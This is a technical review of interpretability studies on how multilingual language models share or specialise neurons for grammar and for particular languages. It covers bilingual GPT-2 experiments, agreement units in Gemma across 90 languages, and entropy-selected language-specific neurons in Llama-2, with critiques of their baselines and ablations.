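If sharing neurons causes transfer between languages, making a model's representations of those languages more alike should improve transfer. Researchers have tried to do this by increasing alignment, the similarity between a model's vectors for matching text in two languages. Alignment is a looser property than neuron overlap, since two vectors can be similar without having the same top-50 neurons.

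Aligning languages more closely inside a model does not always improve transfer between them. *mOthello* (2024) used small models that learn the board game Othello from moves written in several artificial languages. Even when the languages were highly aligned inside a model, training in one did not carry over to another. It did carry over when the model also had to give its answers in a form common to all the languages. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes further training that brought translations closer together inside encoders, especially in layer 8. Accuracy on other tasks did not reliably improve, and aligning only individual tokens often reduced it.

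*PreAlign* (2024) had more success by aligning words across languages earlier. It gives words and their translations similar vectors before the main training begins, then maintains the similarity by mixing languages within the training text. Zero-shot transfer was better than with ordinary joint training. This is closer to a causal test than any correlation, but the mixed text could have improved transfer by itself. Together, the three experiments suggest that alignment is not sufficient for transfer and may help most when it is present from the beginning.

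### English neurons in bilingual models

BLOOM learned dozens of languages at once, which makes it hard to tell how any one of them affected another. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Abderrahmane Issam and three colleagues at Maastricht University avoided this by training models on two languages each. The second language was always English, and the first was one of 15, ranging from German, the closest to English in syntax, to Japanese, the most distant.

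Each model used GPT-2's 12-layer design and trained for 64,000 steps. The training data included English from step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000, and from then on mixed both languages so that the model would not forget the first. Issam and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, because the usual declining rate would have weakened the learning of English when it was added late. They also removed sentences that mixed languages, including about 48 million from the Indonesian data, because mixed text can itself improve transfer.

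To find grammar neurons, the researchers used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in 67 grammatical categories. The two sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is acceptable. For each unit in the model, the researchers recorded the size of its activation at the last token and calculated a t-statistic comparing the acceptable and unacceptable sentences in each category. They counted the top 5% of units in each part of the network as grammar neurons, about 3,200 in total. These include feed-forward neurons and single coordinates inside the attention mechanism, but not the hidden dimensions that the BLOOM study examined.

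The rule always selects 5% of neurons, even in a model that has learned no grammar. It also selects only neurons that are more active on acceptable sentences, so it would miss a neuron that responds strongly to errors.

### Comparing neurons across separate models

Unlike the earlier studies, this one measures overlap between different models' neurons for the same language. Issam and colleagues compared the English grammar neurons of, say, the French–English model with those of the Japanese–English model, and did so for all 105 pairs of first languages. They wanted to see whether English grammar ends up in similar places in models whose first languages are similar.

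Comparing neurons with the same index in different models normally makes no sense, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two feed-forward neurons, along with all their connections, doesn't change what a model does. But these models used the same random seed, so they started with the same weights in the same positions. Some of the overlap could come from this shared starting point rather than from learning.

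The researchers therefore ran the same selection on untrained models with that seed and treated the overlap they found as a control. They used a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing what a third one predicts:

$$\rho_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the overlap between two trained models, $y$ is the syntactic distance between their first languages, calculated from URIEL, and $z$ is the overlap between the untrained models. In a further check, the correlation was −0.01 for models trained only on English, which differed mainly in their tokenizers, so the tokenizers alone do not produce the effect.

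When English was present from the start, the partial correlation in the bilingual models was 0.12 and not significant. When English was introduced at step 16,000, it was −0.23, and it stayed between −0.23 and −0.26 for later starts. Models with similar first languages therefore shared more English grammar neurons, but only when training on the first language began before English was added. m-BERT and BLOOM were trained on all their languages together, which most resembles the condition with no significant correlation.

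The correlation of −0.23 is also small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Its p-value of 0.021 is probably too low, since every language appears in 14 of the 105 pairs and one unusual model would affect all 14. Shuffling the language labels many times and recalculating the correlation each time would give a fairer test.

Models that start English later also see less of it. To separate the two effects, Issam and colleagues trained further models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixed the languages from the beginning. The first language had less influence on these models' English judgements, so the order of training matters. They reported this for accuracy, not for neuron overlap.

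### Adding a sentence in the first language

The researchers repeated the analysis with a prime placed before the English sentence. The prime was a translation of the acceptable sentence into the model's first language. With primes, the models shared more English grammar neurons with each other, and the partial correlation with distance reached −0.37 for the latest start. In the English-only models, it was −0.15 and not significant, so the effect seems to require some knowledge of the prime's language.

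With the prime, grammar neurons were most common in layers 10 and 11, rather than layers 5 to 7. Only a small part of the set stayed the same. That part was larger when the first language was syntactically closer to English. The correlation between its size and syntactic distance was −0.86 when English began at step 16,000, but weakened to −0.51 for the latest start. The researchers think the models with the latest start had seen too little English to form stable grammar neurons.

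This second comparison is within one model, so neuron numbering is not a problem. But both sets of neurons still come from judgements of English sentences. Issam and colleagues did not locate the neurons for French grammar in the French–English model, so they could not check whether English uses the same ones.

### Removing the grammar neurons

Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced accuracy on BLiMP by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for the same number of random neurons, so the selected neurons matter for English grammar. Models of this kind score about 77% on BLiMP, and guessing would score 50%. Most of their ability therefore survived, which means other neurons must matter too.

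By contrast, when the researchers used the same t-statistic to select hidden dimensions and set them to zero, accuracy fell no further than with random hidden dimensions. With a prime, the loss in accuracy rose to nearly 5%, but zeroing random hidden dimensions also reduced accuracy more than it had without one. Stańczak and colleagues and the BLOOM study counted hidden dimensions, although they ranked them with a probe. The zeroing result is a further reason not to assume that a model depends on a hidden dimension because it is informative.

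With a prime, the attention units mattered more than the feed-forward neurons. At the latest starting step, removing attention units did more harm the closer the first language was to English, with a correlation of −0.73. Feed-forward neurons showed no significant relation at any starting step. Because attention moves information between tokens, these units probably carry the structure of the translated sentence over to the English one, which helps if the two languages have similar sentence structures.

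Issam and colleagues also removed only the neurons that qualified both with and without the prime. Accuracy fell more than twice as much as when they removed an equal number that qualified only with the prime. They take this as causal evidence that shared neurons protect English from interference by the first language. A simpler explanation is that neurons selected under two conditions are more likely to be real grammar neurons than those selected under one, so removing them would reduce accuracy more. Matching the two groups by t-statistic before removing them would help distinguish these explanations.

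## Agreement units in recent models across 90 languages

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* identified all its grammar neurons using English sentences, in separate models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied a similar selection method to many languages inside one model, so they could compare neurons directly between languages. They studied seven open generative models, from GPT2-XL (2019) to Gemma-3-4B, but compared languages only in Gemma, a small model that Google released in 2025 and trained on more than 140 languages.

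They call the neurons "units". A unit is one hidden dimension in the output of one layer, so dimension 500 after layer 20 and dimension 500 after layer 21 are separate units. Gemma has 34 layers with 2,560 hidden dimensions each, so it has 87,040 units.

### Finding the units

The method starts from minimal pairs, which are matched correct and incorrect sentences such as "The sisters sing" and "The sisters sings". The English pairs again come from *BLiMP*, which uses templates written by linguists to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena. Aggregate human judgements matched the labels 96.4% of the time.

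Like Issam and colleagues, Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They ignored the sign, so that −3 and 3 count as equally strong. For each phenomenon, they then compared the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with Welch's version of the t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_g - \bar{a}_u}{\sqrt{s_g^2/n_g + s_u^2/n_u}}$$

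Here $\bar{a}_g$ and $\bar{a}_u$ are the unit's average strengths on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $s_g$ and $s_u$ are the standard deviations, and $n_g$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of sentences. If a unit averages 2.0 on grammatical sentences and 1.8 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 sentences in each group, $t$ is about 4.5. The 1% of units with the highest $t$, or 870 units in Gemma, form the set for that phenomenon.

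Dividing by the spread avoids the main fault of PROBELESS, and scoring each unit separately keeps the near-copies that greedy searches tend to skip. The 870 units could therefore represent far fewer than 870 distinct signals. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a dimension that separates the two kinds of sentence after layer 20 will often still do so after layer 21.

Because the method ignores the sign, a shared unit may also work in opposite directions in two languages, as with the earlier rankings.

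### Do the same units recur in English?

Overlap between two languages is hard to interpret without knowing how much two samples from a single language would overlap. Stańczak and colleagues did not report this for their 43 languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured it by splitting each set of 1,000 English pairs in half and selecting units from each half. Averaged over the seven models, 63% to 95% of the units were selected from both halves, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% by chance. When they split the pairs into five groups of 200, 21% to 84% of the units were selected from all five.

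As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap between the units found in the two halves of the data fell to 1.03%. This rules out units that rank highly whatever the labels are, such as the outlier dimensions in XLM-R. Units could still be responding to a superficial difference between correct and incorrect sentences that recurs in BLiMP's templates, because shuffling the labels removes that difference too. A better check used three other English benchmarks, which differ in sentence length and construction. The units found with these overlapped significantly with those found using BLiMP.

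### What ablation costs

To test whether the models use these units, the researchers selected the units using half of the BLiMP pairs, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. A model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across all phenomena and models.

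| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% of units, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Setting the selected 1% of units to zero reduced accuracy over four times as much as zeroing random ones. Selection made much less difference in the last two rows. In the last row, every replaced unit was set to the same number, the average over all units in all layers, so units that normally stay far from that average changed a lot. As a result, replacing even random units reduced accuracy considerably.

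The loss also varied widely between models. It averaged 7.61 points, but was 20.91 in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral-7B, and only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where the effects were inconsistent. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average is 3.9. The comparisons between languages therefore use the model in which the selected units matter most.

Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how consistently units recurred and how much accuracy the model lost when those units were zeroed. Random units are also a fairly easy baseline, because the selected units might be important for processing English in general, and zeroing them would then reduce accuracy on every phenomenon. Zeroing the units for one phenomenon and testing the model on an unrelated one would help separate a specific effect from general damage.

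### Agreement compared with other grammar

In English, different kinds of agreement share many units. BLiMP tests subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement (*these cars*, not *these car*) and anaphor agreement (*the girls* with *themselves*, not *herself*). Across the seven models, each kind shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other two, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement. No unit was in the sets for all 67 phenomena, but one unit in Gemma was in the sets for 52.

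Some of these units may respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. They conclude that agreement units mainly capture syntax, since this overlap is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But 13.33% is only slightly below the 15% for anaphors, and well above the 6% to 8% for other grammatical phenomena.

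A unit that responds to any unlikely word could do so in every language, and would then count as a shared agreement unit. The cross-language comparisons had no equivalent control for unlikely words, so it is unclear how many of the shared units simply respond to them.

### English compared with Russian and Chinese

The Russian data came from RuBLiMP (2024), which covers 45 phenomena, and the Chinese data came from SLING (2022), which covers 38. Both have 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. In Gemma, on average, 66% of the Russian units, 82% of the Chinese units and 83% of the English units recurred across halves of the data.

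On average, an agreement phenomenon in Russian shared 9.99% of its units with one in English, or about 87 of 870. The average for Chinese and English was 2.22%, or about 19 units. Two random sets would share 1% on average, or 8.7 units. The table breaks these averages down by the kind of agreement in Russian or Chinese. "Same language" means the language in the first column.

| Kind of agreement | Other agreement, same language | Non-agreement, same language | English agreement | English non-agreement |
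|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian anaphors | 26.3% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Russian noun phrases | 26.3% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Russian floating quantifiers | 24.3% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Russian subjects and predicates | 22.3% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Chinese anaphor number | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Chinese classifiers and nouns | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Chinese anaphor gender | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

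Comparing the last two columns separates units for agreement from units that rank highly for any kind of grammar, a control the 43-language study lacked. Russian agreement shares about 10% of its units with English agreement and about 5% with the rest of English grammar. So roughly half of the overlap above chance is specific to agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that some agreement units are shared but many are language-specific, because overlap is much lower between languages than within one. But much of that gap comes from comparing unlike phenomena. The 9.99% overlap between Russian and English is an average over every pairing of phenomena, including pairs such as Russian case agreement and English anaphors. It is fairer to compare it with the overlap between different kinds of agreement within Russian, which is 22% to 26%. Russian and English therefore share about two fifths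 as much as two kinds of Russian agreement do.

The second column supports their conclusion better. Russian agreement shares 16% to 19% of its units with Russian phenomena unrelated to agreement, which is more than it shares with English agreement. In Gemma, the language therefore seems to matter more than the type of grammar. The benchmarks may contribute to this result, since RuBLiMP takes its sentences from existing texts and BLiMP generates them from templates. Units that respond to sentence style would increase the overlap between phenomena from the same benchmark.

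In Chinese, overlap with English is at chance for both kinds of anaphor agreement. Anaphor number shares 1.04% of its units with English agreement and 1.08% with other English grammar, although its own units recur reliably within Chinese. The average overlap of 2.22% is above chance only because of classifiers, which Chinese requires between a numeral and a noun. The classifier must suit the noun, such as *běn* for books. Classifiers overlap the most with English, which is odd because English has no such system. One possible explanation is that a wrong classifier resembles a poorly chosen word, and some English agreement units also respond to such words.

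The Chinese figures also cast doubt on the claim that different kinds of agreement share units in Chinese as they do in English. Classifier agreement shares only 0.5% of its units with the two kinds of anaphor agreement, which is less than expected by chance.

### Chance overlap when agreement sits in certain layers

The chance level of 1% assumes that a set of units could come from anywhere in the model. It is too low if the model handles agreement in two languages in the same few layers. De Varda and Marelli avoided this problem, but the Gemma study did not.

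Kryvosheieva and colleagues also searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. In that search, the units for English subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, while those for several other phenomena were concentrated in the initial ones. If all the agreement units in two languages came from Gemma's last eight layers, which have 20,480 units, chance overlap would be

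$$\frac{870}{20{,}480} \approx 4.2\%.$$

An overlap of 10% would then be little more than twice the overlap expected by chance. The comparison with other phenomena would not correct for this, because phenomena in the initial layers would overlap less with agreement for the same reason. Calculating the expected chance overlap separately for each layer and adding up the results would solve the problem.

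### Why these percentages differ from earlier ones

The 20% average for the older models in the 43-language study can't be compared directly with the 10% for Russian and English, because the earlier sets contained 50 of the 768 hidden dimensions in one layer, so chance alone produced an overlap of 6.5%. The table compares several results on two scales. "Share of possible excess" is the overlap above chance as a percentage of its maximum, so 0% means chance and 100% means identical sets.

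| Comparison | Set and pool | Overlap | Times chance | Highest possible | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT and XLM-R, average pair | 50 of 768 | 20% | 3.1 | 15.4 | 14% |
| m-BERT, Spanish and French number | 100 of 768 | 70% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 66% |
| Gemma, Russian and English agreement | 870 of 87,040 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Gemma, Chinese and English agreement | 870 of 87,040 | 2.2% | 2.2 | 100 | 1% |

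The overlap between Russian and English in Gemma is higher relative to chance than the overlap between Spanish and French in m-BERT, but far lower as a fraction of the maximum possible excess over chance. Changing the scale can't settle which pair overlaps more, because the studies also used different ranking methods and searched for different things. The neurons in the earlier work predict a word's grammatical properties, such as whether it is singular or plural, while Gemma's units distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

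### Subject–verb agreement in 90 languages

Russian, Chinese and English have different kinds of agreement. To compare languages more uniformly, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used MultiBLiMP (Jumelet, Weissweiler and Bisazza, 2025), a collection of minimal pairs built automatically from Universal Dependencies treebanks. It tests subject–verb number agreement in 90 languages, which form 4,005 language pairs.

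Overlap in Gemma ranged from 71.84% (625 of 870 units) for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Two languages can therefore share most of their agreement units, at least if they are close relatives. The overlap between Serbo-Croatian and Czech is about as high as that between two halves of the Russian data. A pair with no overlap could plausibly arise by chance. Two random sets of 870 units would share none about once in 6,500 draws, so among 4,005 random pairs there is a 46% chance that at least one would share none.

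To see whether similar languages share more agreement units, the researchers took syntactic similarity from URIEL, a database that describes each language by a list of ones and zeros for features such as whether the verb comes before the object. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) each have three ones, two of them in the same positions, so their similarity is $2/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{3})$, or 0.67.

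URIEL lacks some features for many languages. Issam and colleagues used a version that fills the gaps with guesses based on a language's relatives and neighbours, which makes related languages look more alike in syntax than the records show. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept only the 57 languages with complete records. They also dropped ten pairs that URIEL listed as maximally similar even though their features differed, leaving 1,586 pairs.

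The rank correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.460, so similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The published p-value, about $10^{-83}$, assumes that the language pairs are independent, but each language appears in up to 56 of them. A correlation of 0.46 would be significant even with only 57 independent observations, so the association is probably real, though its cause is less certain.

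### Explanations other than syntax

Languages with similar syntax are often related, and related languages also have similar words. Croatian *znaju* and Czech *znají* both mean "they know", and their plural endings are nearly the same. Gemma might share units between these languages because their endings are similar, regardless of word order. The effect of genus in XLM-R is ambiguous in the same way.

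Shared word pieces can't explain all of the overlap in agreement units, because Russian shares far more units with English than Chinese does, though neither Russian nor Chinese uses the Latin alphabet. But they could explain much of the variation among the 57 languages. Serbian would be a good test, since it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and converts between them almost letter for letter. If the same Serbian sentences shared far fewer units with Czech when written in Cyrillic, part of the sharing would depend on spelling. Comparing only unrelated languages would help separate the effect of similar syntax from that of common ancestry.

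The amount of training text is another possible cause. Many of the languages with the most text online are European, and many of those have similar syntax. If Gemma develops shared agreement units only for languages it has seen often, these languages would overlap even if syntax made no difference. Issam and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every language the same amount of text, a billion tokens, and seven of their 15 first languages used non-Latin scripts. Their correlation was not significant when both languages were present from the start. However, that correlation was for English neurons in separate models, so it does not directly contradict the result for Gemma.

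Noise could also produce the correlation. A language with a small treebank has few minimal pairs, which makes its set of units less reliable. With 50 sentences in each group instead of 1,000, the unit in the earlier example would have a $t$ of about 1.0 instead of 4.5. Among 87,040 units that made no distinction, 870 would exceed about 2.4 by chance, so a real agreement unit of that strength would usually be left off the list. One of the English benchmarks had only 20 pairs in each half, and the units from one half overlapped more with BLiMP's than with those from the other half.

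Suppose every language used the same 870 units, but the method found 90% of them in well-documented languages and 30% in poorly documented ones. Two well-documented languages would then appear to overlap by about 81% and two poorly documented ones by about 9%, even though actual sharing was the same. If the well-documented languages were also similar in syntax, measured overlap would correlate with syntactic similarity.

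A standard correction divides the overlap $o_{ij}$ between languages $i$ and $j$ by the geometric mean of their consistencies $c_i$ and $c_j$, which are the shares of units that recur across halves of each language's data:

$$\frac{o_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_i\,c_j}}$$

For Russian and English, this gives $9.99/\sqrt{65.97 \times 82.52}$, or 13.5%, and for Chinese and English it gives 2.7%. Noise therefore explains little of the difference between those two pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported consistency only for English, Russian and Chinese, so noise could matter much more among the 57 languages. The correlation they reported does not control for noise, training data, script or ancestry.

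### Ablation only within English

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used only English sentences in their ablations, both to find the units and to measure the damage from removing them. They did not test whether removing units found in one language affects performance in another. They describe their analyses as mainly correlational and note that further interventions are needed to establish the importance of the shared agreement units.

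Gemma would be a good model for such a test because it lost the most accuracy in English. One could set the 870 units for Russian subject–verb agreement to zero and measure accuracy on English agreement, then do the same with the units for an unrelated Russian phenomenon as a control. To test whether the units shared by the two languages matter more for English, one could compare the effect of removing only those units with the effect of removing an equal number of Russian agreement units that English does not share. If neither removal had any effect, redundancy could still be the reason.

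The selection method also limits what ablation could reveal because, like de Varda and Marelli's, it finds units that respond to errors already in the sentence. Boguraev and colleagues used an intervention trained on one language to change the verb's number in another. Their intervention acted on directions in the model's activations rather than on sets of individual units.

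## Language-specific neurons found by activation entropy

The studies so far asked whether languages use the same neurons for grammar. Other researchers looked for neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language-Specific Neurons* that such neurons affect how well a model writes a language. When they turned off a set of these neurons, fewer than 0.3% of all the neurons in Meta's Llama-2, the model's French became much worse.

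The study examined feed-forward neurons, whereas most earlier sections cover hidden dimensions. The main models were Llama-2 (2023), with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion. The languages were English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, but BLOOM was not tested in Japanese because it had not been trained on it.

### From activation rates to entropy

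Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. They counted a neuron as active on a token if the output of its activation function was above zero. The share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron is active is its activation probability, $p^k$. They divided each language's probability by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

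$$\tilde{p}^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_j p^j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde{p}^k \ln \tilde{p}^k$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of six other languages. These rates add up to 0.72, so French has a share of 0.60/0.72, or 0.833, and each other language has a share of 0.028. French contributes 0.15 to the entropy and the other six together contribute 0.60, for a total of about 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has the highest possible entropy, ln 7, or 1.95.

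Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because the division removes the overall level of activity, a neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others would also score 0.75. To exclude rarely active neurons, they required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70B model.

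The threshold also determines which languages a neuron is assigned to. A neuron active on 60% of French and Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in the other languages has an entropy of 1.03. If that is in the bottom 1%, the neuron counts as specific to both French and Spanish. A neuron can therefore be "specific" to several languages at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out.

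Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) note in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages are compared. Without Spanish, the same neuron would have an entropy of 0.64 and look specific to French. The cut-off is also a fixed percentage, so the method would return 1% of neurons even for a model with no specialised neurons.

### Why shared grammar neurons never make the list

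A neuron that is active only on plural nouns, in every language, would have an entropy close to the maximum of 1.95 if plural nouns made up about 10% of the tokens in each language. The method selects neurons for not being shared, so it would select none of these neurons even if a model had thousands of them. Finding neurons for French or Japanese is therefore no evidence against shared neurons for grammatical number.

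The list would also omit many grammar neurons that are specific to one language. A neuron active only on French plural nouns would have an entropy of zero, but it would be active on 10% of French tokens, far below the threshold of 51.5%. It could pass only if it were instead active on most French words except plurals. The threshold favours neurons that respond to something present throughout a text, such as its vocabulary or script, over those that respond to a property of some words.

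One way to reduce this bias is to keep the shared neurons and count how many languages share each one. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) does this for ten languages and puts neurons shared by two to nine of them in a separate category. After training to align the languages, the model had fewer neurons specific to one language and more shared ones. These counts do not show what the shared neurons do.

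### Few neurons for English

In Llama-2-70B, the method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million feed-forward neurons. English had only 836, while the other six languages had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). The seven counts add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language, but the average was slightly lower in the 7B model, at 1.4.

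English makes up 90% of Llama-2's training text, while none of the other six languages exceeds 0.2%. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer language-specific neurons. BLOOM fits this pattern, although its training text is more balanced. English has the largest share of that text (34%) and the fewest language-specific neurons (445), while Indonesian has the smallest share (1.4%) and the most (2,823).

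Part of the gap arises because the entropy rule treats any value below zero as inactive. Llama's activation function can return small negative numbers, which still affect the layer's output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of a neuron's values in each language and selects the neuron if its values for one language, or a small group, overlap little with the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 188 neurons for English alone, compared with 61 under the entropy rule. Their average value was 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, and 70% of them had a negative average on English. The entropy rule can't identify a neuron as English if its values are lower on English than on other languages. But the newer method also found far fewer neurons for English than for French (780), so the zero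 threshold doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Where the neurons are

About 7,000 of the 34,527 language assignments in Llama-2-70B are in the second of its 80 layers, while layers 5 to 47 have roughly 100 each and the last four have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's vectors for translations of the same questions. The vectors quickly became more alike in the early layers and less alike towards the end, the reverse of the pattern in the neuron counts. Tang and colleagues infer that the first layers convert each language into a common form and the last layers convert it back into that language's words.

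The concentration in the last layers seems to hold in more models than the concentration in the first layers. In BLOOM, the first nine of 30 layers have only five assignments in total, and most assignments are in the last few layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4% of the neurons selected by the entropy rule are in the first five of 32 layers and 58% are in the last six, according to the 2026 study's layer counts.

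Few of BLOOM's language-specific neurons are in its middle layers, where a smaller BLOOM model had the most overlap across languages in its neurons for number and gender. A model could therefore have both shared grammar neurons and language-specific neurons, mostly in different layers.

### Turning the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero and measured perplexity in every language. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had turned off. They saw similar patterns in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

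They also had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each row of the table gives the scores after they turned off one set of neurons.

| Neurons turned off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Chosen at random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
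| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 1.84 |

Turning off a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 points on average, while turning off another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63, nearly half as much. Turning off random neurons made almost no difference. The French score fell almost as much without the Spanish neurons (from 4.19 to 2.57) as without the French ones (to 2.50).

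Chinese and Japanese also affected each other, and Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of their neurons were the same. How surprising this is depends on the baseline. Random sets of the sizes found in Llama-2-70B would share about 12 neurons, or 0.2%, if they were drawn from the whole model. But 23% of the 23,000 selected neurons are labelled Japanese, so a random Chinese set drawn from that pool would overlap nearly as much as the real one. The whole-model baseline is too low because both sets come from the same small pool, while the selected-pool baseline is probably too high because the entropy rule favours neurons with few languages.

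The distribution-based study provides clearer evidence of a link. In Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the neurons for Chinese were specific to Chinese and Japanese together. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the characters the two languages share. Chinese and Japanese grammar differ considerably, so characters are a more likely reason than grammar.

### Steering the output language

Llama-2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activations of the neurons specific to the question's language to their average values on text in that language. Language accuracy is the share of answers in the expected language.

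| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language accuracy before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Language accuracy after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4 score before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 score after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

Steering had a large effect on the language of the answers, but the quality scores rose by only 0.16 on average, and the Vietnamese score fell. The Indonesian score rose by just 0.12, even though the share of answers in Indonesian went from 40% to 99%. Either GPT-4 hardly penalised answers in the wrong language, or the steered answers were worse in some other way.

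In another example, Tang and colleagues gave the model a question in Spanish about how to improve time management. When they turned off the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones, the model answered in fluent Chinese, apart from an English "Time" at the start. Researchers have since tested this kind of switching on newer models and with other ways of choosing the neurons.

### Do the selected neurons matter?

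In later tests, some of the selected neurons affected the model's output, but many seemed to have little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy rule selected 4,587 neurons, and only 989 of them were also among the single-language neurons of *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. The test replaced the values of one language's neurons with their averages on the other languages, then measured how much the average negative log-likelihood of text in that language increased. An increase of 0.69 means that the probability of the correct token has halved.

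| Neurons replaced | Number, all languages | Increase in the target language | Increase in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Selected only by entropy | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Selected only by the newer method | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

The neurons selected only by entropy did the least damage to their own language and the most to others, despite being the largest group. Most of the neurons selected by the entropy rule therefore have weak and poorly targeted effects.

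The effect also depends on the replacement value. Setting the newer method's 188 English neurons to zero increased the measure by 0.01 on English text, while setting them to their averages on other languages increased it by 1.47. These neurons already have values close to zero on English, so zeroing them changes little. Moving random neurons by an equivalent distance had about 1% of the effect, averaged over the seven languages, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage.

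The effect of turning off these neurons also seems to depend on the type of task. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. Turning off the entropy-selected neurons left English accuracy at 46%, lowered Chinese from 34.7% to 34.1% and *raised* Vietnamese from 37.2% to 38.3%. Turning off equal numbers of random neurons instead gave lower accuracy in all three languages. Le and Li conclude that a neuron's preference for a language does not make it necessary for that language. However, guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so the Chinese and Vietnamese scores had little room to fall.

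Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on two tasks in English, then tested it in other languages. Zeroing the Hindi neurons lowered accuracy only from 75.0% to 74.4% on natural language inference, where the model just has to choose a label. In question answering, where the answer has to match a phrase in the target language, exact matches fell from 38% to 23% for Hindi and from 56% to 33% for Chinese. These results may mean that the neurons matter more for producing words in a language than for understanding it, which would also fit their concentration in the last layers.

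### Damage to a language may not be damage to its grammar

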